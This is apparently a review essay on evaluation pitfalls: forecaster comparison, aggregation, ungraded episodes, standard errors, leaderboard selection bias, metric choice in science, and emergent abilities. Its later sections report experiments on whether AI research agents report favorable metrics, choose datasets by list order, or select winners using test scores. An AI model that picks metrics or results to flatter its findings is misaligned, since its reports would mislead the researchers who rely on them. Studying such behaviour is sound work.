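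The simplest way to compare two forecasters who answered different sets of questions is to use only the questions they both answered. Subtracting one score from the other on each question cancels the effect of that question's difficulty. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, point out that the shared set shrinks as more forecasters join and may be empty for two financial analysts who cover different industries. In the forecasting tournament they studied, participants chose their own questions, and about 66% of the possible forecasts were missing.

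Even when forecasters answer the same questions, the evaluator must decide how much each question should count. A forecaster who always states the base rate $b$ has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and so ranks higher.

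When forecasters share too few questions, evaluators can adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula

$$\text{adjusted score}_i = \text{Brier}_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the estimated difficulty of question $i$ and $\bar\gamma$ is a reference average. If $\gamma$ is 0.05 for easy questions and 0.22 for hard ones, and $\bar\gamma$ is halfway between, A's adjusted average is 0.146 and B's is 0.116, so B wins.

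The result depends on how well the evaluator can estimate $\gamma$. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the mean Brier score on each question from each system's score. This works if many systems answered the question, but if only one did, the mean is that system's own score and the difference is zero. A more general method jointly estimates each forecaster's skill and each question's difficulty, so it can compare two forecasters with no questions in common, as long as they are linked through questions shared with other forecasters.

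ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, relies on such links to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters answered its questions once, in July 2024, while AI systems keep answering new ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported adjusted scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, though the two had answered none of the same questions. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but warned that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, had made a similar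 objection in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

The adjustment is still much better than the raw average. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, cites the institute's simulations, in which adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Dominus also found a new problem in how the benchmark presents the results. It converts adjusted scores to an index from 0 to 100 using the average difficulty of all questions so far, so index values from different dates are not comparable. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on questions from prediction markets fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the question pool had become harder, although neither their forecasts nor their adjusted score had changed.

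A direct comparison, where possible, avoids these problems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a head-to-head comparison, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Item response models, which Hofmann and colleagues use for language models, do more than subtract difficulty. Bo and colleagues adapted one to the Brier score, so that a forecaster's estimated expertise depends most on the events that best separate good forecasters from bad ones. Estimates from the first three years of the tournament predicted forecasters' fourth-year Brier scores better than their earlier average Brier scores did.

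That is good evidence for the model, but the model assumes that one kind of expertise explains all the results. If forecasting car sales and forecasting telecom earnings are separate skills, no adjustment can rank the two analysts. Bo and colleagues also treated missing forecasts as missing at random, which is doubtful when people skip questions they expect to get wrong. They first fitted the model to unusually active forecasters, among whom only 8% of forecasts were missing.

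### Average scores or wins

A mean and a count of wins can disagree. One agent beat its reference on four of six problems but had a much worse mean. Using a mean requires that a point be worth the same on every task, while a count of wins works even if the scales aren't comparable. Both can hide a single dangerous scenario.

A less obvious problem with average ranks is that they depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method P beats method Q on three of five tasks. P's average rank is 1.4 and Q's is 1.6. Then someone adds method R, which comes last on the three tasks P wins and falls between Q and P on the other two. P's average rank becomes 1.8 and Q's stays at 1.6, which puts Q ahead. R is worse than Q on every task, and adding it gives no new information about P or Q. An agent that ranks methods this way can therefore change the winner by adding a weak baseline. P's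 direct win rate against Q would still be three out of five.

### Results that nobody graded

An average also needs a rule for cases without a score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) shows how much that rule can matter. Liu audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on several benchmarks, including one where an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. Nine models ran this benchmark under two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools): Generalist, which is general-purpose, and Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark. On the 41 tasks that involved the reservation database, Generalist was 13 points less accurate, so using a general-purpose scaffold seemed to reduce accuracy substantially.

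The benchmark grades an episode only after the agent calls a terminating tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. The grader therefore ran on only 51% of its episodes, against 98% for Tool-Calling, and the leaderboard recorded the ungraded episodes as failures. Liu replayed the saved actions and graded every episode by the benchmark's own rule. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, which left the two agents tied.

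Leaving out the ungraded episodes would also have been wrong. The episodes the grader skipped had a lower success rate than the ones it scored, so excluding them would have raised Generalist's accuracy to roughly 0.59, well above Tool-Calling's.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) uses a better rule for episodes that no one can grade. It reports a lower bound that counts them all as failures and an upper bound that counts them all as successes. For Generalist, the bounds would have been about 0.30 and 0.79, too wide to tell which scaffold was better. The benchmark also separates infrastructure failures from episodes in which the agent ran out of budget. An agent that runs out of budget has failed, and dropping those episodes would reward it for getting stuck.

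Much of Generalist's gain in the corrected result came from tasks that only required reading the database. An agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. Generalist still trails Tool-Calling for seven of the nine models, five of them by only 1 to 3 points, and leads by 10 or 11 points for the other two. Someone counting wins would still prefer Tool-Calling, although Liu warns that there is too little data to tell whether the small gaps are real.

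The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning within about five weeks, but as of November 3, 2026, the stored scores had not changed. Liu recommends printing the graded fraction next to every score. A label such as "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have alerted careful readers to the problem. Research agents would benefit from the same habit, because a crashed run and a wrong answer can both be recorded as zero in a results file. Liu cites a review of 50 code repositories in which none reported failed or skipped runs.

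### How much of a difference is noise

Once the scores are complete, we still need to know whether the difference between them could be luck. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions and get 700 and 730 right. If an agent treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its random error) is about 2.0 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance.

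But the models answered the same questions, so the agent should look at the difference on each one. Suppose they got the same result on 910 questions, only the first model was right on 30, and only the second was right on 60. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d_i)}{n}}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference on question $i$, here 1, 0 or −1. That comes to 0.94 points, so the gap is more than three standard errors. Pairing helps because questions that are hard for both models no longer add noise.

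Treating related cases as independent has the opposite effect and makes results look too certain. If questions come in groups of $m$, such as ten questions about one passage, and scores within a group have correlation $r$, the true standard error of the average is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With $m = 10$ and $r = 0.3$, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 questions on 100 passages provide about as much information as 270 independent questions. In simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), ignoring the groups made standard errors too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

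The same mistake is easy to make with repeated runs. An agent that runs 100 questions ten times each has 1,000 results but only 100 questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by repeatedly drawing whole groups of results, such as all ten for a question, at random with replacement and measuring how much the overall result varies. The right group depends on the claim. If an agent tests a method on five datasets with 200 cases each and concludes that the method will work on new datasets, the sample size that matters most is five.

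Comparing many models can also produce false findings. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions, which gives 15 pairs. Five of the differences were significant at the 5% level, but only three remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In a simulation with four equally good models, uncorrected tests found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time.

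### Picking the best of several variants

Selecting a model by its test score biases that score upward. Suppose an agent trains ten variants of a model, tests them all and reports the best. Even if the variants are equally good, random error will put some scores above the true accuracy and some below, and the agent will report a variant whose score is too high by chance.

If $k$ equally good variants have independent, normally distributed errors, the chance that all of them fall below $x$ standard deviations above the mean is $\Phi(x)^k$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one does. The expected maximum is therefore

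$$c_k = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, k \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{k-1} \, dx$$

standard deviations above the mean, where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

| Variants | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_k$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.51 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, a variant with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.45 points. The best of ten such variants will score about 72.2% on average, so selection alone adds 2.2 points. Choosing the top variant is still reasonable, but its score tends to overstate its true accuracy.

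Variants of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If their scores have correlation $\rho$, the expected gain is $c_k\sqrt{1-\rho}$ standard deviations. With $\rho = 0.9$, the best of ten gains only about 0.7 points in the same example.

On public leaderboards, readers usually know neither the number of variants nor their correlation. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where people vote between two models' answers, and released the best. They calculate how many variants a company could have privately tested before its published lead stopped being convincing evidence that it has a better model than a given competitor. That number depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated, so the result is a curve.

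It is easy to use the wrong correlation. In one family of fine-tuned models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The pooled figure mostly reflects the larger benchmark, which has 14,042 questions. The smaller one has only 1,319 but counts equally in the average, and it contributed 91% of the random variation. With 27 variants, a correlation of 0.90 implies a gain from selection of about 0.6 standard deviations, while 0.46 implies about 1.5. The correlation of the average also depends on what is treated as random, since it rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects within the larger benchmark instead of single questions.

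Yang and Chen examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even if no developer had privately tested several variants and submitted the best, so this kind of selection matters only for the other three. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which is significant without selection. If that model was the best of 27 variants, the lead is significant only if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for the effect of selection on the other estimates. In each comparable model family that Yang and Chen could measure, the lowest correlation between any two models was 0.79 or less. These results don't show that the company behind the top model tested hidden variants.

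The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. An AI research agent breaks that assumption if it revises its method after each result and selects results by test score, so even an accurate count of its attempts would not be enough to correct the final score. Testing the chosen method on a fresh set of questions would correct for the selection, provided the agent uses that set only once, after making its choice. In the example with ten equally good variants, the winner's expected score on new questions is 70% again.

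## What audits of human research show

People who analyze data also choose metrics out of habit, as the spread of the claim about precision-recall area shows. Their habits matter here because they give us a human baseline for judging the errors of AI research agents, and because language models learn from the papers these people write.

### A catalogue of pitfalls

Researchers in biomedical image analysis, who write programs that find tumors in scans or outline cells under a microscope, have examined how they choose metrics unusually closely. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, asked the organizers of 138 competitions from 2018 to 2022 why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the organizers had followed common practice. In three competitions, they had unknowingly ranked the entries on two versions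 of the same metric.

Common practice can also spread a mistake. In 2018, a well-known competition on outlining cells used the name "mean average precision" for a metric that differed from the established one. Precision normally means TP/(TP + FP), but the organizers used TP/(TP + FP + FN). For a program that finds 80 of 100 cells and adds 10 false ones, the first formula gives 89% and the second gives 73%. Influential later papers adopted the new metric under the old name, so anyone who learns from this literature can easily confuse the two.

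Reinke and colleagues collected such problems from 62 experts through a Delphi process, in which a coordinating team surveys the experts, revises its draft based on their answers, and repeats this until they agree. They also asked for examples on social media. Their catalogue lists 37 sources of pitfalls. When the team searched for the pitfalls elsewhere, it found 68% in research papers and 11% in online resources such as blog posts, including 8% that appeared in both. The remaining pitfalls, about 29%, appeared in neither, so a model trained only on older texts would have had little direct warning about them.

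One of the catalogue's three main classes is treating a task as the wrong type of problem. Suppose a scan shows one lesion of 900 pixels and two of 50 pixels each. The Dice coefficient, the usual metric for outlines, is F1 calculated on pixels. A program that outlines the large lesion perfectly but misses both small ones scores 0.95. A program that finds all three but marks only 80% of each lesion's pixels scores 0.89. If a doctor wants to know whether new lesions have appeared, the task is to detect lesions, and the second program does this better despite its lower Dice coefficient.

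Another class of mistake is choosing a metric that ignores a relevant property of the problem. For example, accuracy penalizes a program equally for grading a severe case as mild and for grading it as moderate. The remaining class is misapplying a suitable metric. If most of the images come from one patient, a simple average mostly reflects that patient. Results can also depend on the code, because two popular image benchmarks treat tied confidence scores differently and can give the same predictions different values of average precision.

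### From a description of the problem to a metric

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) turned this knowledge into a procedure for choosing metrics, and an online tool guides users through it. Seventy-three experts developed the procedure through five workshops and nine surveys, and every part needed more than 75% agreement.

Users first write a "problem fingerprint", a list of answers to fixed questions about the type of problem, what matters in practice (such as exact boundaries, or one error being worse than another), how large and complex the target structures are, how common each class is, and what the program outputs. In the lesion example, answering the question about problem type would already have changed the task from outlining lesions to detecting them.

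The answers then set the path through a decision tree. For a program that sorts whole images into classes, the tree leads to expected cost if some errors are worse than others. Expected cost is the average harm per case, based on the cost the user assigns to each kind of error. Otherwise the tree leads to accuracy, balanced accuracy or the Matthews correlation, depending mainly on how common the classes are in the test data and in the population of interest. The experts also recommend ROC area by default when the program outputs scores, and a calibration metric if the user needs one. For outlining, the tree usually combines an overlap metric such as Dice with one that measures errors at the boundary. The last step covers how to apply the chosen metrics, including how to average over patients.

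By design, the procedure does not take into account how the program works. Developers often train a network to maximize a version of the Dice coefficient, but Maier-Hein and colleagues point out that this is no reason to evaluate it with Dice. An agent that reuses a network's training objective as the evaluation metric makes this mistake.

There is no established correct answer for which metric is best, so the team could test its advice only by seeking consensus, inviting outside criticism and working through examples. Median agreement in the final round was 93%, which is strong evidence of what experts think, but experts can all miss the same thing. For example, expected cost, a metric from speech recognition, entered the procedure only after people outside the group suggested it on social media. The experts then preferred it to weighted kappa, the customary metric for ordered grades in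 medical imaging. They disagreed about calibration, and some argued that researchers should assess it only with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

### Leakage across the sciences

The best-known survey of errors in machine learning for science, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found data leakage in 294 papers. Princeton University's online version of the list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The share of affected papers ranged from 18 of 122 in one neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

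Only four of the 22 reviews mentioned a poor choice of metric. This doesn't show that poor choices are rare, because Kapoor and Narayanan were collecting reviews that had found leakage. They call their total a lower bound and say it doesn't come from a coherent sample. Most of the reviewers also read only the papers, not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had complete code and data, and found errors in four. These four were the only ones that claimed complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers, and in the fourth it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in area under the ROC curve.

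Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty. One of them reported an ROC area of 0.85 on test data that contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 and found that the model was not significantly better than any of the four baselines.

### Benchmarks for language models

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covers papers closer to the work of AI research agents. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. The review examined construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

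About half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the differences in the other papers are not all noise, but that many of those papers lack the analysis needed for strong claims.

The review itself has weaknesses. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between the reported percentages therefore mean little, although reviewer errors are unlikely to turn a majority into 16%. A language model also cut the initial 2,189 papers to 522 before any person checked them. Bean and colleagues report an F1 of 84% for this step, a score that reflects both papers wrongly dropped and papers wrongly kept. Recall would have been more useful, because people later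 removed the papers wrongly kept.

Exact match, which gives credit only if the answer is identical to the correct one, was by far the most common metric, used in 81.3% of the papers and as the only metric in 40.7%. It is often a sensible choice, but its use led to one of the best-known disputes about language models.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that appear only in larger models and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. On some tasks, performance stayed near zero or chance as models grew, then rose sharply. If this is how models develop, a larger model could acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

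Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric produced the jump. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens (the units of text a model writes, here single digits) and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent, then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy} \approx p^L \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

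For an answer of ten digits and six models that improve in equal steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |
| Expected wrong digits | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first step adds half a percentage point of accuracy and the last adds 65, though each removes one wrong digit. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the weakest model has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it appears to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on successive digits are not independent, but the formula roughly matches the published curves.

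"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric could explain why arithmetic ability had seemed to emerge suddenly in the GPT-3 family. On multiplication and addition problems, accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. The researchers also made vision models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a metric with a sharp threshold.

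Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often people used each metric, since popular metrics will account for many findings of any kind. Schaeffer and colleagues partly address this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores a task with several metrics. They also rescored tasks on which the LaMDA model family had shown jumps in multiple-choice accuracy, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

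One reply is that exact match can be the right metric. Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that these arguments don't debunk emergence. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei's point about arithmetic is that the right answer matters most. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so the jump in usefulness is real. But exact match is a poor metric for predicting when models will be able to add, because it doesn't show progress before the first correct answer.

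Other replies dispute that the jumps disappear. The 2022 paper had already found three tasks on which they remained under metrics that give partial credit. The strongest evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their performance with their training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On four of 12 datasets, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For two of the four, both multiple-choice exams, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and with the Brier score, and found that the threshold remained.

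Exact match can make steady progress look like a jump, but the steady improvement in Brier score before the threshold didn't mean the models were learning the answers. On a question with four options, a model with no knowledge of the subject gets a Brier score of 0.75, summed over the options, if it gives each option 25%. If it puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others, it averages 1.02. It can therefore improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues found that scores before the threshold were no better than 0.75, so reduced overconfidence alone could explain the improvement.

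Later work mostly suggests that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergent abilities but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the claim that the abilities "evaporate" and lists tasks that still show jumps, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches the same mixed conclusion, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside models during training. The original arithmetic results are still a good example of experts choosing a metric that created a finding.

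### What auditors can count

Auditors can find errors by checking whether a paper's numbers are compatible. If 20% of patients are ill and a test has a recall of 90% and correctly clears 80% of healthy patients, its accuracy must be 82%, so a paper that reports 91% contains a mistake. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites an audit of medical image processing by Fazekas and Kovács, which used this method and found inconsistencies in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers. But this check would not catch a paper that correctly calculates the wrong metric.

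*To Err Is Human* (2025) uses a language model to count errors in published AI papers. This makes large audits much easier, but a model may overlook mistakes it would make itself. For example, ChatGPT has repeated the false claim about precision-recall area, and a model that repeats a claim is unlikely to flag it in a paper.

The totals also depend on the auditors' rules. The preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review as affected. The 2024 list counts 16 and 22 from the same reviews. Auditors can limit their discretion by fixing the rules in advance. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) does this for a planned audit of articles from 2022 to 2025. The audit had not been carried out when the plan was published in November. It is meant to record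 what papers report, such as which metrics they use and whether they score individual cases or participants. Judging whether a metric was appropriate is harder, because the auditor also has to know what decision the result was for and how much each error matters.

Some errors that AI agents make are also common in human research. For example, 84% of the benchmark papers compared models without estimating the uncertainty. However, none of these audits provides a comparable rate for inappropriate metrics. The 24% of competitions that followed common practice in choosing a metric may include many whose metric was fine. Fei and colleagues found metric misalignment in about two thirds of agents' runs, but that rate can't be compared with error rates in published papers, which have been through peer review. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks and use graders who don't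 know who made each choice.

High human error rates are also a reason to doubt that people will catch the agents' mistakes. The four flawed civil war papers all appeared in leading political science journals, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that no one could have found the errors by reading the papers. Someone who reads only an agent's final report is in the same position as those journals' reviewers.

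## Controlled experiments on how models choose

At least one experiment has given people and language models the same test of how well they choose methods. In *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024) built StatQA, a benchmark where the task is to choose the statistical methods that suit a question about a table of data. People can choose a statistical test badly in the same way they can an evaluation metric, by using the customary one when some fact about the data rules it out. Pearson's correlation test, for example, assumes roughly normal data, unlike Spearman's.

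### Statistical questions with a known answer

StatQA built each question from a known answer, whereas benchmark authors usually write the question first and then ask an expert for the answer. Software picked a method and some columns from a real table, checked that the data met the method's conditions (such as sample size, data type and normality), and put the column names into a question template. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded each question, and two postgraduate students in statistics checked the results. This produced 11,623 questions.

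StatQA tests whether a model can choose the right statistical methods, without requiring any calculation. The model receives the question, the column names, the number of rows, each column's data type and whether its values follow a normal distribution. It must list the relevant columns and every method that applies, and it gets credit only if both lists are exactly right. The models answered a sample of 1,163 questions, and the human participants answered 117 of those.

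| Who answered | Help | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 44% |
| GPT-4o | one worked example | 49% |
| GPT-4o | an example and each method's conditions | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, a small open model | none | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | training on similar questions | **77%** |
| Three statistics postgraduates | none | 23% |
| Three statistics postgraduates | reference material | 53% |

The human scores probably understate what the students knew, because anyone who named only one suitable test got no credit if a second also applied. The 77% may be too high, since the training questions came from the same software as the benchmark and the model could have learned the benchmark's conventions along with the statistics.

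All but the weakest models erred most often by choosing a method of the right kind whose conditions the data didn't meet. People more often mistook the kind of task. The models' errors are what we would expect if they follow a familiar pattern and overlook the one fact that should change the answer. The prompt told them whether each column was normally distributed, so a failure to look at the data can't explain these errors. Some of the errors came from missing knowledge. On questions about contingency tables, which count cases by category, GPT-4o's score rose from 27% with one example to 65% when the prompt also listed each method's conditions.

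*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 404 questions, 91 of them from StatQA, covering 18 areas of statistics. For 198 questions, the model gets a dataset and a toolkit of 35 statistical functions. The functions do the arithmetic, so the model has to pick one, set its parameters and interpret the output. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these questions around a chosen function, and the researchers reviewed them.

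GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% of all 404 questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%. Both models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The scores also don't show how often a model gets ordinary statistical questions right, because when two older models both answered a standard question correctly, the researchers rewrote it to make it harder and usually kept the new version only if at least one of the two then failed.

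StatABench grades the final answer, so a low score doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong method. To find out, the researchers examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B, also an open model, got right. In 19 of them, DeepSeek-V3 called the wrong function or failed to call one it needed. For example, it looked for outliers when the task was to compare two variances. In nine others, it ran the right function but misread the result. Its errors on the other ten were mostly in format or parameters.

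The researchers found that DeepSeek-V3 scored 54% on the 198 questions with datasets with the basic software, and 85% with CrewAI, a framework for running AI agents. Many of the model's apparent errors of choice therefore depended on the software around it. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the gap between the models comes mainly from differences in statistical ability.

A limited search found no comparable test for metrics, in which a model has to pick a scoring or aggregation rule and one answer is right. The closest match was *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), which compares metrics for testing language models, and ways of averaging across tasks, on properties such as how consistently they rank models. It does not test whether an AI agent would choose the better option.

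The statistics benchmarks can't fill this gap because the right statistical test usually follows from the question and the data, while the right metric often also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A fair test of metric choice would have to state those harms or stick to questions that mathematics can settle, such as whether absolute error is suitable for comparing probability forecasts.

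### Two equally valid metrics

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes the most direct experiment on how research agents choose metrics. The researchers tested whether agents report whichever metric makes their results look better. This is hard to test with familiar metrics, because an agent may have a good reason to prefer one of them, so they invented a task and two metrics that no model could have seen in training.

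In the task, the agent has to develop a classifier that accepts or rejects sequences of symbols. Each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colors. The correct answer depends on a hidden rule, which the classifier has to learn from examples. The rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red".

Both metrics are weighted versions of accuracy. If $s_i$ is the number of different shapes in sequence $i$ and $c_i$ is the number of different colors, then

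$$\text{shape-weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i s_i \,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)}{\sum_i s_i} \qquad\quad \text{color-weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i c_i \,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)}{\sum_i c_i}$$

where $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the classifier gets the sequence right and 0 otherwise. A sequence with four shapes and one color counts four times as much in the first metric as in the second. Nothing in the task makes shapes more important than colors, so neither metric is better.

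The researchers then made the two metrics diverge by adding noise to the test data. In one version, they gave wrong labels to 30% of the sequences with all four shapes, which lowers shape-weighted accuracy more. In the other, they mislabeled 30% of the sequences with all four colors, which lowers color-weighted accuracy more. A simple classifier that scored about 95% on both metrics in training got 68.0% shape-weighted and 71.5% color-weighted accuracy with the shape noise, and 66.6% shape-weighted and 61.6% color-weighted accuracy with the color noise. An agent that chose metrics to make its results look good would therefore report only color-weighted accuracy with the shape noise and only shape-weighted accuracy with the color noise.

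Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can turn a research task into a finished paper. They also varied which metric the instructions mentioned first, and ran each system ten times in each of the four conditions. The table shows how many of each system's runs reported only the shape metric, both metrics or neither.

| First in the instructions | Noise lowers | Agent Laboratory: shape only | both | AI Scientist v2: shape only | both | neither |
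|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape metric | Shape metric | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Shape metric | Color metric | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Color metric | Shape metric | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Color metric | Color metric | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

When the shape metric came first, Agent Laboratory reported it alone in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the color metric would have made the results look better. The logs show that the system made this choice while planning, before it had any results. When the color metric came first, the system reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs. Order clearly mattered, but the system wasn't simply taking the first metric listed, because it never reported the color metric alone when that came first. The other system didn't either, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

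The only hint of favorable reporting is in the last row. Agent Laboratory reported just the shape metric in three of ten runs when the noise made that metric look better, and in none of ten when the noise made it look worse. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.21). The AI Scientist v2 reported the shape metric alone only twice, both times when it looked worse. Luo and colleagues conclude that the choices were arbitrary and that they found no evidence of deliberate misuse. That seems right, though with ten runs per condition they could easily have missed a weak tendency toward favorable reporting.

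The AI Scientist v2 used neither of the two weighted accuracies in 16 of its 40 runs, reporting F1, training loss or measures of its own instead. The phrase "metrics like" in the instructions left some room for this, but the instructions also called for the final test performance on the metrics provided. F1 could be a reasonable addition, but training loss can't replace either metric because it doesn't measure performance on the test data. A habit of using customary metrics could also explain replacing an unfamiliar metric with F1, but the paper doesn't report how often each substitute appeared.

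The results show that an irrelevant detail can determine which metric an agent reports. In a real project, where one metric fits the question and another doesn't, an agent with this weakness could choose the wrong one because of how someone worded the request. The experiment doesn't measure whether agents choose appropriate metrics, because both metrics were valid by design.

The same weakness appeared in a larger experiment on choosing benchmarks. The researchers gave each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, in random order and under meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82% of those it chose the first four on the list. A random choice would pick those four about once in 4,845 runs.

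The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets more often when the prompt included the best known result on each dataset. With those results, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% without them. The easy datasets were the ones with the highest known results. The reason for the shift is unclear, because these datasets may make it easier to get a good score, but their existing results are also harder to beat.

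### Choosing among finished results

Luo and colleagues found much stronger evidence of favorable reporting when the systems had to choose between finished experiments. Both systems try several approaches to a problem and use a built-in reward function to select the best one. The selection should use only training and validation data, but in both systems the reward function has access to the test scores.

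The researchers collected 20 projects and took five candidates from each, whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test scores. They made a second version with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Each system chose a winner ten times per project in each version, for 200 trials per version. Reversing the test scores would not have affected the choices of a system that ignored them.

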